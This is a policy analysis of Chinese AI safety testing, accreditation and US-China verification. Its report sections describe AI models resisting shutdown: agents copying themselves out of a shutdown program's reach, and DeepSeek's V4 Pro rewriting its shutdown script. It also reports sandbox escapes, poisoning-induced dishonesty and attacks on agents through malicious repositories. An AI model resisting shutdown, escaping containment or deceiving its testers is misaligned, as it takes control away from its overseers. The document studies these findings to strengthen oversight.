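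Testers also need access to secret information for the most dangerous tests. In the United States, the National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret environment since April 2024. Chinese technical institutions do not appear to have similar links with cyber and biosecurity experts, or with police channels that would allow classified tests. The Asia Society also thinks that Chinese testers work less closely with developers than the American centre does, though CnAISDA seems to have good relations with the leading Chinese laboratories. This evidence is limited because outsiders would be unlikely to hear about a secret testing programme.

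The Asia Society describes the fragmentation as deliberate, which makes the gap harder to close. Xi has divided the AI portfolio among senior leaders. Cai Qi, his chief of staff, has influence over CAC through the Party's cyberspace commission. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang coordinates science and technology policy, and Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing manages industry, partly through MIIT. Giving one of their agencies the power to approve frontier models would also give that leader more power than the others.

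China's planned AI legislation could still force the government to choose a testing body. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, said that China was speeding up AI legislation and would set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Developers and operators would have to manage risks better and disclose incidents and vulnerabilities, while transition periods and regulatory sandboxes would ease the burden on them. In March 2025 the legislature's standing committee had promised only to strengthen its research on AI legislation. Phoenix, a Chinese news outlet, reported no plan for a testing body in its account of Wang's remarks. But if the law requires tests throughout a model's life, it would have to say who carries them out or who checks the results.

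The other development is the new dialogue with the United States, in which American testers will need Chinese counterparts. The Asia Society thinks this could lead China to concentrate testing in a few members of CnAISDA and give them real power. BAAI would be an awkward choice because the US government put it on a trade blacklist in March 2025. CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory seem more likely.

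### Who would judge the judges

Each of those two bodies has a conflict of interest. The Shanghai AI Laboratory would be testing models that compete with its own for users, researchers and prestige. It might judge its own models too leniently or a rival's too harshly. Even if it were fair, a company would have reason to fear handing over unreleased weights, because the laboratory could use them to improve its own work.

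Yet the laboratory is good at testing partly because it builds models. People who have trained a model know how to retrain it to reveal hidden abilities, and can tell whether a failure comes from the model or from a badly written test. The government could keep this skill and reduce the conflict of interest by separating the testers from the model builders and having someone else examine the laboratory's own models. A second team could also repeat any test that led to a refusal of accreditation. Yao's call in July for open methods and reproducible evaluations supports this kind of checking, although the most dangerous tests would have to stay secret.

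CAICT's conflict is harder to fix because it comes from its parent ministry, MIIT, which is supposed to make China's technology industry grow. If CAICT failed a leading Chinese model, it would be reporting the failure to officials who had promised their own superiors good news. The ministry could favor the developer without falsifying any results, by setting a low pass mark or letting the developer fix the problem after release. The ministry's priorities can also change with its leadership, and in November the legislature removed the minister, Li Lecheng.

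China has dealt with a similar conflict before. Its Ministry of Railways had both run and regulated the trains for years by the time of the Wenzhou crash in 2011. The government abolished the ministry in 2013 and gave the two jobs to separate bodies. The United States did much the same in the 1970s, when Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had spent years both promoting and regulating nuclear power.

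CAC has less interest in selling AI, but it has a conflict of its own. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. Under him, a testing institute would face constant pressure to spend its time on political content.

Supporters of a state institute can reply that an institute independent of any powerful body would have to ask companies for their models, as the British institute does, and a company could refuse. DeepSeek's absence from the second round of commitments shows that even well-connected Chinese bodies can't rely on companies to cooperate voluntarily. A ministry's backing would make refusal much riskier, and could also protect the testers from pressure by a large company with allies in a provincial government.

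This is a strong argument for giving the institute legal powers, but a weaker one for putting it under MIIT. The State Council could grant the same powers to an agency that reports to it directly and has no targets for the growth of the industry, and companies would still have to cooperate. But state backing can't protect the testers from the state, and no Chinese institute will be independent of the Party. If the leadership wanted a model released before a rival American one, the institute's director would have little chance of stopping it.

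The quickest workable arrangement is probably to divide the job among existing bodies. TC260 would write the standard, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT would each run the tests, and CAC would block a model's launch until both had reported. China would still need to extend the law to in-house and open-weight models. The testers would also need a way to report a dangerous result to the State Council without asking MIIT first.

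## Whether tests can show that a frontier model is safe

CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory could provide the people to test China's frontier models, but a pass would be only as reliable as the tests. Both organisations have published enough results to give some idea of what their tests can detect.

### What Chinese evaluators test now

The newsletter ChinAI followed three Chinese safety benchmarks and wrote in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* that only CAICT's seemed to get regular updates. In July 2025 CAICT released assessments of 15 models that write computer code: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. One of its concerns, Zhang and colleagues note, was how often people without professional skills could get complete attack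 code from a model. This is a better question than whether a model contains information about hacking, because it concerns what the model adds to an amateur's abilities.

ChinAI found that CAICT left most of its results anonymous, so other laboratories can't easily check them. For example, CAICT reported that one Chinese reasoning model gave harmful answers 200 per cent more often when testers tried to trick it. That means the rate tripled, but a rise from 1 to 3 per cent would be a much smaller problem than a rise from 20 to 60 per cent. CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group also tested DeepSeek's R1 model and found that 6 per cent of the reasoning it wrote out before answering touched on sensitive categories. CAICT called this a new type of content security risk.

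For its 2026 round of tests, CAICT invited companies to register their products, planned the testing for June and July, and promised to issue certificates and publicise the results. This is the closest thing China has to accreditation of models, though participation is voluntary. The tests cover coding models, AI smartphones and platforms for developing large models, among other things, so a customer would have to read a certificate closely to know what it certified.

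MIIT's industrial information security centre is building a benchmark that is closer to the filing tests. Its six headings include fairness, privacy and trustworthiness as well as content safety, as Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. None of them refers to weapons or escaping human control. The centre also plans to cover 31 risks in five categories. The national standard has 31 risks too, so the new benchmark will probably give companies a common way to show that they comply with existing rules. Its designers want to combine human oversight with automated "fuzzing", which means feeding a system many odd inputs to see what breaks it.

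The Shanghai AI Laboratory uses two thresholds, a yellow line and a red line, to sort the models it tests into green, yellow and red zones. A model in the green zone needs only routine monitoring. The laboratory's first evaluation, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), placed every model tested in the green or yellow zone. No model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or for uncontrolled AI research.

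The laboratory's latest evaluation, version 1.5 of the same report, came out in February 2026 (Liu, Yu and colleagues 2026, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*). Most of its new tests used models available by the end of January, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several Chinese models. It did not update the earlier tests on biological and chemical weapons. Some of the main results were:

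| Risk | What the testers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Gave models up to five attempts at each of 32 simulated targets | The best model scored 0.335 out of 1, the best Chinese model 0.190, and none completed the longest attack |
| Unsafe outside code | Exposed AI agents to malicious code repositories | The attacks worked 82 to 95 per cent of the time |
| Learned dishonesty | Trained models on data containing a few bad examples | A share of 1 to 5 per cent was enough to make models dishonest on unrelated subjects |
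| Self-replication | Told agents to keep a service running while another program shut down its copies | 18 of 21 models launched extra copies at least once, and seven moved out of the program's reach at least once |

In the self-replication test, the testers told each agent that its main mission was to keep the service available and that it must take appropriate measures if copies disappeared, so a model that moved to safety was following its instructions. The test therefore shows that some models can copy themselves, but it provides little evidence about whether they would do so against their operators' wishes. It also used older models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek's V3.

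Liu and colleagues write that no model got past any of the three web firewalls in their cyber test, but their table of scores shows three models, including MiniMax's M2.1, getting past one firewall each. An institute that refused certificates to models with this ability would first have to find out which was right.

Liu and colleagues concluded that the threat of sophisticated cyberattacks by AI acting alone remained low, but less than six months later OpenAI's models broke out of their sandbox. MiniMax's M2.1 had scored zero on attacks that required several linked steps, and before the end of the year the company reported that its M4 model could link software flaws to escape a sandbox. The two tests were different, so the comparison is rough, but a test result is clearly weak evidence of what a developer's next model can do.

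*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of tests that Zeng Yi's Beijing institute published in the same month as the Shanghai laboratory published its own. China has tests but no agreement on which of them a frontier model should have to pass.

### What companies publish and promise

Companies do most of the testing themselves, and outsiders see very little of it. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results that it could match to a particular model for 31 releases, or 3.6 per cent. Only nine of those had results available by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases, and the remaining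 13 had some kind of disclosure but no matching result.

SemiAnalysis counted published test results, not tests, so its figures don't show that companies released 826 models untested. Every public chatbot that went through the filing had to undergo the content tests, but companies rarely publish the results. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattacks without disclosing the evaluations. The count also starts in 2021, before ChatGPT, when few people expected safety results for a language model. Unpublished tests can make a model safer, but they give outsiders no reason to trust it. Anyone who wanted to check a model before using it would have found a published result in about one case in 100.

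In December 2024, 17 companies signed the industry alliance's commitments, pledging to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including with attacks by their own staff. Five more companies joined when the alliance updated the commitments in July 2025. The quoted pledges don't include publishing the results, so a company could keep them and still fail the SemiAnalysis review.

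DeepSeek has gone further than the common pledge. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of a policy for systemic risks, under which it approves online services and open weights separately. It compares each new model with the strongest existing open-weight model and with the leading closed models, in each of its four risk areas. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes the three levels that result:

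- **L1:** The model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish its weights under standard procedures.
- **L2:** The model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must analyse how close it is to the red lines, reduce the risks and get approval from its ethics committee.
- **L3:** The model matches or beats the leading closed models in at least one risk area. DeepSeek may publish the weights only if its analysis documents a safety margin below the red lines, and the committee must again approve.

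Before publishing any model's weights, DeepSeek will also test the model without the filters that protect its online service, since people who download it don't get those filters. This is an improvement on testing only the chatbot.

However, the levels are relative to a model's competitors rather than a fixed level of danger. Suppose DeepSeek approves an L2 model that is slightly better at cyberattacks than anything else people can download. Later models are then compared with that one, so another developer's equally capable model is only L1. Each model may add little to the existing risk, but a series of small increases can still lead to a model that nobody would have approved at the start.

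DeepSeek also relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. The company's own people decide, through an ethics committee of at least seven members drawn from management and from teams such as safety, legal affairs and products. The committee may invite outside experts when necessary. Liu (2026) observes in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that it remains to be seen whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. Western companies have similar problems, as their frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who decides, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

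DeepSeek paid for an outside evaluation of its V4 Pro model. The evaluators state in Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) that they designed and ran the tests, that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and that the fee did not depend on the outcome. They found that the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40 per cent of runs without the company's filters and 12 per cent with them. Faisal (2026) points out in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* that this behaviour appeared in scripted tests, not in live use.

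An embarrassing result is fairly good evidence that the client did not control the evaluation. But Concordia AI also helped write the framework from which DeepSeek takes its red lines. The same small group therefore sets the standard, advises on it and examines the models, and a national institute would need more examiners than this one group.

MiniMax restricted the public version of M4, and it strengthened its own systems after the model attacked them. M4 also found and repaired many serious flaws in widely used open-source software, which explains why the company did not withhold it entirely. But outsiders can rely only on MiniMax's own claims about what M4 can do and how well the restrictions work.

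### What a clean run of tests proves

Testers can prove that a model has a dangerous ability by getting it to use that ability once, but they can't prove in the same way that it lacks one. They can at most calculate an upper bound on how often the model fails under particular conditions.

Suppose that a model has a fixed chance *p* of giving a dangerous answer to each question, and that the testers draw *n* questions independently from the same source. The chance that all *n* answers are safe is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The testers look for the highest value of *p* that would still give them a clean run 5 per cent of the time:

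(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model gives 2,000 answers without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is no higher than 3/2,000, or 0.15 per cent. Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three. The 95 per cent means that a model with a higher failure rate would get through 2,000 answers without a failure less than one time in 20.

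A rate of 0.15 per cent is one failure in about 670 answers. That would be excellent for a test of politeness and is far better than the filing tests require, but it is poor for a test of whether a model gives instructions on making a pathogen. If people sent the model a million such requests, it could answer 1,500 of them and still be consistent with the test result. The testers would need three million answers without a failure to bring the limit down to one in a million.

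Tests of agents are usually much smaller because each run takes a long time. The Shanghai laboratory's self-replication scores are all multiples of 10 per cent, which suggests ten runs per model. DeepSeek's R1 never moved itself to safety in that test. With only ten runs, the exact formula is more accurate than the shortcut, and it gives an upper limit of 26 per cent for R1's true rate. A model that moved itself to safety in one run out of five on average could still have scored zero.

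The rule of three also assumes that future questions will resemble the test questions, and this matters more than the size of the test. If one odd phrase makes a model drop its safeguards, and the phrase appears in one ordinary question in a million, a random set of 2,000 questions has about a 0.2 per cent chance of including it. The model will almost certainly pass, and the testers will be correct that it rarely fails in ordinary use. But an attacker who discovers the phrase will use it in every question, and the model will fail every time.

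Something similar happened with R1, although the fault was less serious. Researchers at Peking University found that the innocent-looking phrase "The distance between two paths in a tree" sent the model into an endless chain of reasoning. Strings of random characters could have the same effect. Nobody would have thought to put that phrase in a safety test, and thousands more questions about violence or politics would not have revealed the problem.

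Testers can search for weaknesses deliberately instead of drawing questions at random. This finds more faults, but the rule of three no longer applies, because a clean result now depends on how clever and persistent the testers were. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a motivated attacker might draw out more than their own methods did. They also found that detailed instructions generally helped models break into systems, but some models that failed with detailed instructions succeeded with simple ones. A tester who tried only detailed instructions would have recorded these models as unable to break in. Models may also behave differently when tested than in ordinary use, so a clean record is weaker evidence than the number of trials suggests.

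### Testing 100 models

A regulator has to make decisions from test results, and will sometimes pass dangerous models and fail safe ones. Suppose developers submit 100 models, five of which are dangerous. The test catches 80 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly fails 10 per cent of the safe ones. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

On average, the test would catch four of the five dangerous models and pass one, but it would also hold back nine or ten of the 95 safe models. The developers whose models failed would all tell the ministry that their models were safe, and most would be right. The regulator could not tell from the test alone which four of these developers were lying or mistaken.

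The certificate would still be informative, because the share of dangerous models would fall from one in 20 before the test to one in 86 or 87 among those that passed. That is a large improvement, though perhaps not enough for a model whose misuse could kill many people.

A second test can help, depending on how the regulator combines the two. The table shows the average results if both tests have the same error rates and err independently.

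| Rule | Dangerous models that pass, out of 5 | Safe models held back, out of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 1.0 | 9.5 |
| A model must pass both tests | 0.2 | 18.1 |
| A model that fails may pass on a second test | 1.8 | 1.0 |

The last rule is roughly equivalent to letting a developer appeal and take another test. It helps honest developers, but it nearly doubles the number of dangerous models that pass. A dangerous model resubmitted unchanged would have about an even chance of passing within three attempts. An institute should therefore require real changes before retesting a failed model, and should count the earlier failure as evidence.

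The least realistic assumption here is that the tests are independent. If the Shanghai laboratory and CAICT both used the same question bank, an unsafe model that passed one test would probably pass the other, and the second test would add little. Using different methods is more valuable than adding a second examiner. This is a reason not to merge China's competing benchmarks too quickly, even though they are untidy.

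The institute would also have to measure its own error rates. It could estimate how often it misses dangerous models by having researchers secretly train some models to be dangerous and mixing them with the others. The rate of false alarms is harder to measure, because the institute would need models it knew to be safe, which is what the tests are supposed to establish.

The right balance depends on how much harm each mistake does. If the institute holds back a safe model, a company loses customers for some months. If it approves a dangerous model that runs only on a company's own servers, the company can add filters or switch the model off. If it approves a dangerous open-weight model, the mistake is permanent. It would make sense to apply the strict rule to open-weight models and accept the extra false alarms, although most leading Chinese developers publish weights and would have safe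 models held back.

### Open weights after approval

A certificate for an open-weight model covers the file that the developer submitted, but not the modified versions that anyone can make from it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes the consequences. Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), which makes some of the most capable open-weight models in the world.

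Removing a model's safeguards takes little effort. A small number of harmful training examples can undo its training to refuse, and an attacker can get the model to write them. Some methods for making models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge hide it instead of deleting it, and researchers have recovered it by training the models on as few as ten unrelated examples. A company can also weaken the safeguards without noticing when it trains a model on its own harmless data.

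Tse and colleagues distinguish between ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and organisations with the resources of an AI developer. Running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power, so ordinary users can't do much with a model the size of M4, which has 2.7 trillion parameters. But a professional team can strip the safeguards once and publish the altered version, and then anyone who can run the original can run the unsafe copy.

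Standard tests, in which someone asks a model questions and reads the answers, give only a minimum estimate of what a malicious user could do with an open-weight model. Tse and colleagues want auditors to have full access to the weights and the model's internal workings, so that they can measure how dangerous retraining and editing could make it. They also argue that the threshold for calling an ability dangerous should be lower for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because nobody can add a filter or block a user after its release.

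They leave loss of control out of this argument because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Concordia AI's own results for DeepSeek's V4 Pro make that omission look questionable. The model interfered with its shutdown script more than three times as often without DeepSeek's filters, and people who download the model run it without them. This is only one scripted test, but it is a reason to include loss of control in tests of open weights.

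A developer's best protection is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. A model can't recover knowledge it never had, and recent studies found that filtered models resist harmful retraining much better than models repaired afterwards, with no loss on unrelated tasks. But a user can still supply the missing information in a document or through a search tool, and researchers don't yet know exactly which texts produce which abilities. To check the filtering, an institute would also have to inspect the training data, not just the finished model.

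At best, a certificate for an open-weight model could record that a skilled team with a stated budget failed to make the model dangerous. That is useful on the day of release, but it becomes less reliable as attackers' methods improve and computing power gets cheaper.

### What imperfect tests can still do

The better argument for accreditation is that tests are good at finding large problems, and that a state that doesn't test will miss even those. Supporters can make this argument without claiming that a pass proves safety.

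Small tests are very good at finding common failures, though poor at ruling out rare ones. A model that interferes with its own shutdown in 40 per cent of runs has only about a 0.6 per cent chance of getting through ten runs without doing it. Published results suggest that today's models still have many common failures. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that, in another set of tests, DeepSeek's newest model had stronger safety controls than its predecessors but could still disable software meant to shut it down.

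Testing can also show which fixes work. When the Shanghai testers added a short safety reminder to their agents' instructions, attacks through malicious code fell from 95 to 3 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and from 86 to 3 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only from 88 to 87 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K2. A regulator that required the reminder for every model would have nearly eliminated these attacks for some companies and barely reduced them for others, and could only have learned this by testing each model.

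The sceptics' best answer is that a certificate may make people careless. A bank that would have tested a model itself might rely on the certificate instead, and a minister might stop worrying once a model had passed. This risk would be smaller if the institute, rather than simply certifying a model as "safe", listed the dangers it had looked for, the number of trials, the methods its testers used to attack the model and the failures it found.

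Test results can also support decisions between approval and refusal. Tse and colleagues recommend staged or restricted release for models in the yellow zone, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 this way. Because the model could help both attackers and defenders, Z.ai first let selected security partners evaluate it in controlled settings. It then widened access and offered the model online, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Each stage gave more people a chance to find faults while the company could still fix them.

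An institute could make such stages compulsory for models with worrying but uncertain results. A weak test would then have to justify only the next step, and a mistake at an early stage would do less harm. The final step, releasing the weights, would still be risky because no earlier stage can show what thousands of strangers will do with them. For a model close to a red line, the institute could omit that step, as it did at first with the imaginary Lantern.

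## Whether accreditation can work amid competition with the United States

A Chinese regulator would find it harder to keep a dangerous model off the market if an American company released an equally dangerous one the same week. The accreditation proposal therefore depends partly on what the United States does. It also depends on whether anyone abroad would trust a Chinese certificate. In autumn 2026 the two governments agreed to discuss AI risks, but neither promised to withhold a model from release.

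### From Washington to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. China's commerce ministry counted them as the two sides' first AI dialogue, though diplomats had held one in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Asia Society, that earlier channel ended after the American president changed, mainly because generalist diplomats ran it without the support of a technical body.

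Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results of Xi's visit. On AI, the governments agreed to set up a dialogue about risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November, and open a channel for telling each other about incidents. The White House text, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly identical but uses the term "super intelligence", which is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not only for systems that far surpass people. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but the Chinese text still uses "AI".

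Neither text mentions slowing development or testing models before release. The Center for American Progress had hoped the September meeting would start to give efforts to control AI time to catch up with its abilities. Trump said that month he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

The incident channel is the most concrete result, but the governments have published few details about it. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would count. By mid-November the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

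Chinese negotiators had meant to settle some of this in November. According to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account of the state broadcaster, they hoped to agree on which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control, how quickly a government must report it, and what should happen if it fails to. An institute would have to define a serious loss of control anyway to set a pass mark, so the talks could help accreditation even if the negotiators never discussed it.

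On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, said he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue included no commitment to slow down.

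Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong 2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent saying afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. The Chinese account doesn't mention military AI, so the evidence for that agreement comes only from the American side. Neither Bessent's remarks nor the Chinese account supports the headline of BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

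The competition continued during the week of the summit. The US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) listed AI chips among the unresolved disputes. In Shenzhen, Trump also spoke against global regulation of AI, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026).

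It is unclear whether the promised dialogue session took place. On 24 November Caixin still described it as scheduled for that month, and neither government appears to have announced it by early December. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the talks in Shenzhen as the session. Caixin's description accompanied Gilad Abiri's article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?", 2026), which proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That discussion would cover the substance of accreditation.

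### How American testing compares

A Chinese company that faced compulsory tests could complain that its American rivals face only voluntary ones. The June 2026 executive order lets developers decide whether to participate, but American officials have other ways to stop a release.

| | American framework since June 2026 | China's existing filing | A strict Chinese institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | No | Yes, for public services that could sway opinion | Yes, for models near the frontier |
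| What do the tests cover? | Cyber capabilities | Mostly content | Cyberattacks, weapons, deception and loss of control |
| Can developers read the criteria? | No, the benchmark is classified | Yes | Partly, since some tests must stay secret |
| What follows a bad result? | Nothing automatic, though officials can use export controls | The service can't launch | The institute refuses or restricts release |

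The Asia Society points out that a process built for cyber defence may miss biological risks and models that act on their own. A strict Chinese institute would require more of developers on paper than the American government does.

The US government restricted both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 under an administration that wants to beat China, so rivalry doesn't always stop a government from holding back its own companies. But these were improvised decisions about particular models, so they are weak evidence that the US would accept a permanent accreditation requirement.

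China has also held back its own developers while an American rival was ahead. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but needed regulators' approval before it could open it to the general public at the end of August, nine months after ChatGPT's release. Regulators worried mainly about what chatbots would say about politics, which the Party has always treated as urgent. The Party hasn't yet shown that it would delay a release as long over the risk of cyberattacks or loss of control.

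### Checking a model and checking a country

Even perfect tests of what a model can do wouldn't show one government whether another was keeping an agreement between them. Suppose China and the United States both promised to test every frontier model before release. American experts could examine a certified Chinese model for months and learn nothing about a second model that the developer had never submitted.

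Countries may break an arms control agreement that has no inspectors, as the Soviet Union did when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) covers biological weapons, chemical weapons, nuclear security and export controls, including cases in which countries broke the rules. It stresses robust verification, but also the need to adapt to fast technical change and to balance openness against security.

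Most proposals for verifying AI agreements start with computing power. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) examines ten ways to detect secret training runs or secret data centres. Some need little or no help from the suspected country, some need its permission to inspect, and some depend on rules about the chips themselves. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also describes computing power as one of the most promising things to monitor, because developers can't train frontier models without a great deal of it. But a record of computing shows only that someone trained a model, not that anyone tested it or that a company held it back when it failed.

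An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence website, considers a demanding arrangement in which each country must declare its largest training runs in advance and let the other monitor them. This makes sense if neither country thinks a small, temporary lead would turn into a lasting monopoly, and if rushing to catch up in an emergency would do more harm than secrecy does good. If a large lead would be decisive, each side has a strong reason to hide its best work. The two countries' beliefs about the race may therefore matter as much as the monitoring equipment.

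*US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western scholars (Shih, Song et al., 24 November 2026), draws lessons from past cooperation and examines how governments could turn broad aims into verifiable claims. It presents three approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, as complementary.

Three methods could help check a developer's claim that it released the same model it submitted for testing. Under oversight, inspectors could compare the developer's records and interview its staff. For a mathematical proof, the developer could publish a digital fingerprint of the weights before the test, which anyone could later compare with the released file. Data centre infrastructure could help if it kept a reliable record of which model ran there.

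Each method has a difficulty. Inspectors may see trade secrets. The fingerprint is easy to check for open weights, but users of a closed model never receive the file, so they would need a more elaborate proof that the company is running the certified version. Monitoring equipment is useful only if both governments trust its maker, and the Chinese government has little reason to trust American chips that report on their users.

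Shih and colleagues are cautious about what is feasible now. Some mechanisms are more mature than others, and finding practical arrangements that both countries accept will take more research, trials, and work with officials and companies. They want to prepare for more capable systems and do not offer a finished treaty.

An earlier Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), is more hopeful about some kinds of agreement. One scheme it considers workable would need special verification hardware in data centres, plus a jointly verified data centre that can run computations without exposing private information. The report is much less hopeful about detailed rules for mobile AI devices in areas such as weapons. The promise to keep humans involved in military decisions, which Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting, may therefore be among the hardest to check.

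China would need this for a bargain in which each country held back dangerous models on condition that the other did too, but it doesn't need any of it to accredit its own models.

### Recognising each other's results

Mutual recognition means that one country accepts another's test results or certificates without repeating the work. It would save developers time, but it would require much more of governments than the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects.

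Getting countries to recognise each other's approvals has been difficult in other industries. Around 30 countries, not including China, accept each other's security certificates for computer products under an arrangement called the Common Criteria, but generally only at the lower levels of assurance. Even a formal agreement evidently doesn't oblige either side to trust a particular product. American and Chinese aviation regulators agreed in 2017 on procedures for recognising each other's approvals, yet the C919 airliner entered service in China in 2023 without an American type certificate.

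Testers in the two countries would first have to agree on which filters and tools to use, how many attempts to make and how much retraining to try. DeepSeek's V4 Pro interfered with its shutdown script much more often without the company's filters, so two honest laboratories could publish very different figures for the same model if only one of them used the filters.

They would also have to allow for chance. Suppose a model misbehaves in 15 per cent of runs on average and each laboratory runs the test ten times. About one laboratory in five would see no misbehaviour, and nearly as many would see it three or more times. If a Chinese laboratory reported none and an American one reported three, officials might suspect a cover-up when the difference was only chance. Agreeing in advance on larger samples would prevent some of these disputes.

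Secrecy is a harder problem because the American benchmark is classified, so Chinese testers can't repeat it. Tests for biological weapons risks have to stay secret too, and publishing the questions would also let developers train their models to pass. The kind of jointly verified data centre that the Oxford report describes might help. The developer would supply the weights, the testers would supply the questions, and the machines would release only the agreed results. Both sides would still have to be sure that the machines couldn't secretly copy the weights or the questions.

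Finally, each country would have to trust the other's testers. Americans would see a Chinese laboratory under a ministry that promotes AI as biased, and the White House's plan to supervise senior staff at its own testing centre would do little to reassure Beijing. The Asia Society says American assessments of Chinese models are sometimes politicised, and an official of China's internet regulator has accused unnamed countries of producing false test reports. Washington would not even let British testers go first in September, so it is unlikely to accept a Chinese certificate instead of an American test.

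The two countries could start smaller, by having their laboratories test the same published AI model and compare results. American and Soviet scientists did something similar in 1988, when they set up instruments at each other's nuclear test sites to compare ways of measuring explosions. Two years later, their governments ratified a treaty that had been pending since 1974. The Carnegie Endowment suggests sharing approaches to testing whether models can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade control, and using unofficial talks for the less sensitive parts.

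Open weights make such comparisons easier, because a foreign laboratory can download a Chinese model and test it without anyone's permission. Chinese testers can't do the same with closed American models. A Chinese certificate for an open-weight model could therefore earn trust even without an agreement, if foreign laboratories kept repeating the tests and getting similar results. A bank in Indonesia might accept such a certificate long before the US government did.

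### Whether China would refuse a model that failed

The argument from competition is strongest when refusing accreditation would do little good. Suppose a Chinese open-weight model has failed a test and has a 30 per cent chance of being dangerous, roughly as in the earlier example of 100 models, where about four of every 13 or 14 models that failed were dangerous. Suppose also, using invented amounts, that a dangerous model would do 20 billion yuan of damage in China, while holding this one back would cost the country 2 billion yuan in lost business.

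The expected damage from releasing the model is 30 per cent of 20 billion yuan, or 6 billion. This is three times the cost of waiting, so a purely selfish Chinese government should refuse. But if an American company has already published the weights of an equally dangerous model, criminals can use that one instead. If refusal then prevents only a quarter of the damage, it saves 1.5 billion yuan and costs 2 billion, so release looks better.

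It therefore matters how the rival released its model. The leading American models are closed, which gives their developers some chance to block criminals and fix mistakes. A closed American release doesn't give everyone the same tool, so it does little to justify publishing the weights of a dangerous Chinese model. It also doesn't make a Chinese model any less likely to escape from its developer's computers.

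This calculation leaves out military power and the benefits of leading the world in AI. An official who believes a few months could decide the contest will put the cost of waiting far above 2 billion yuan, and may approve almost any model for release. If Matt Sheehan's doubts about a decisive advantage are right, ordinary estimates of damage and lost sales are a reasonable guide for accreditation.

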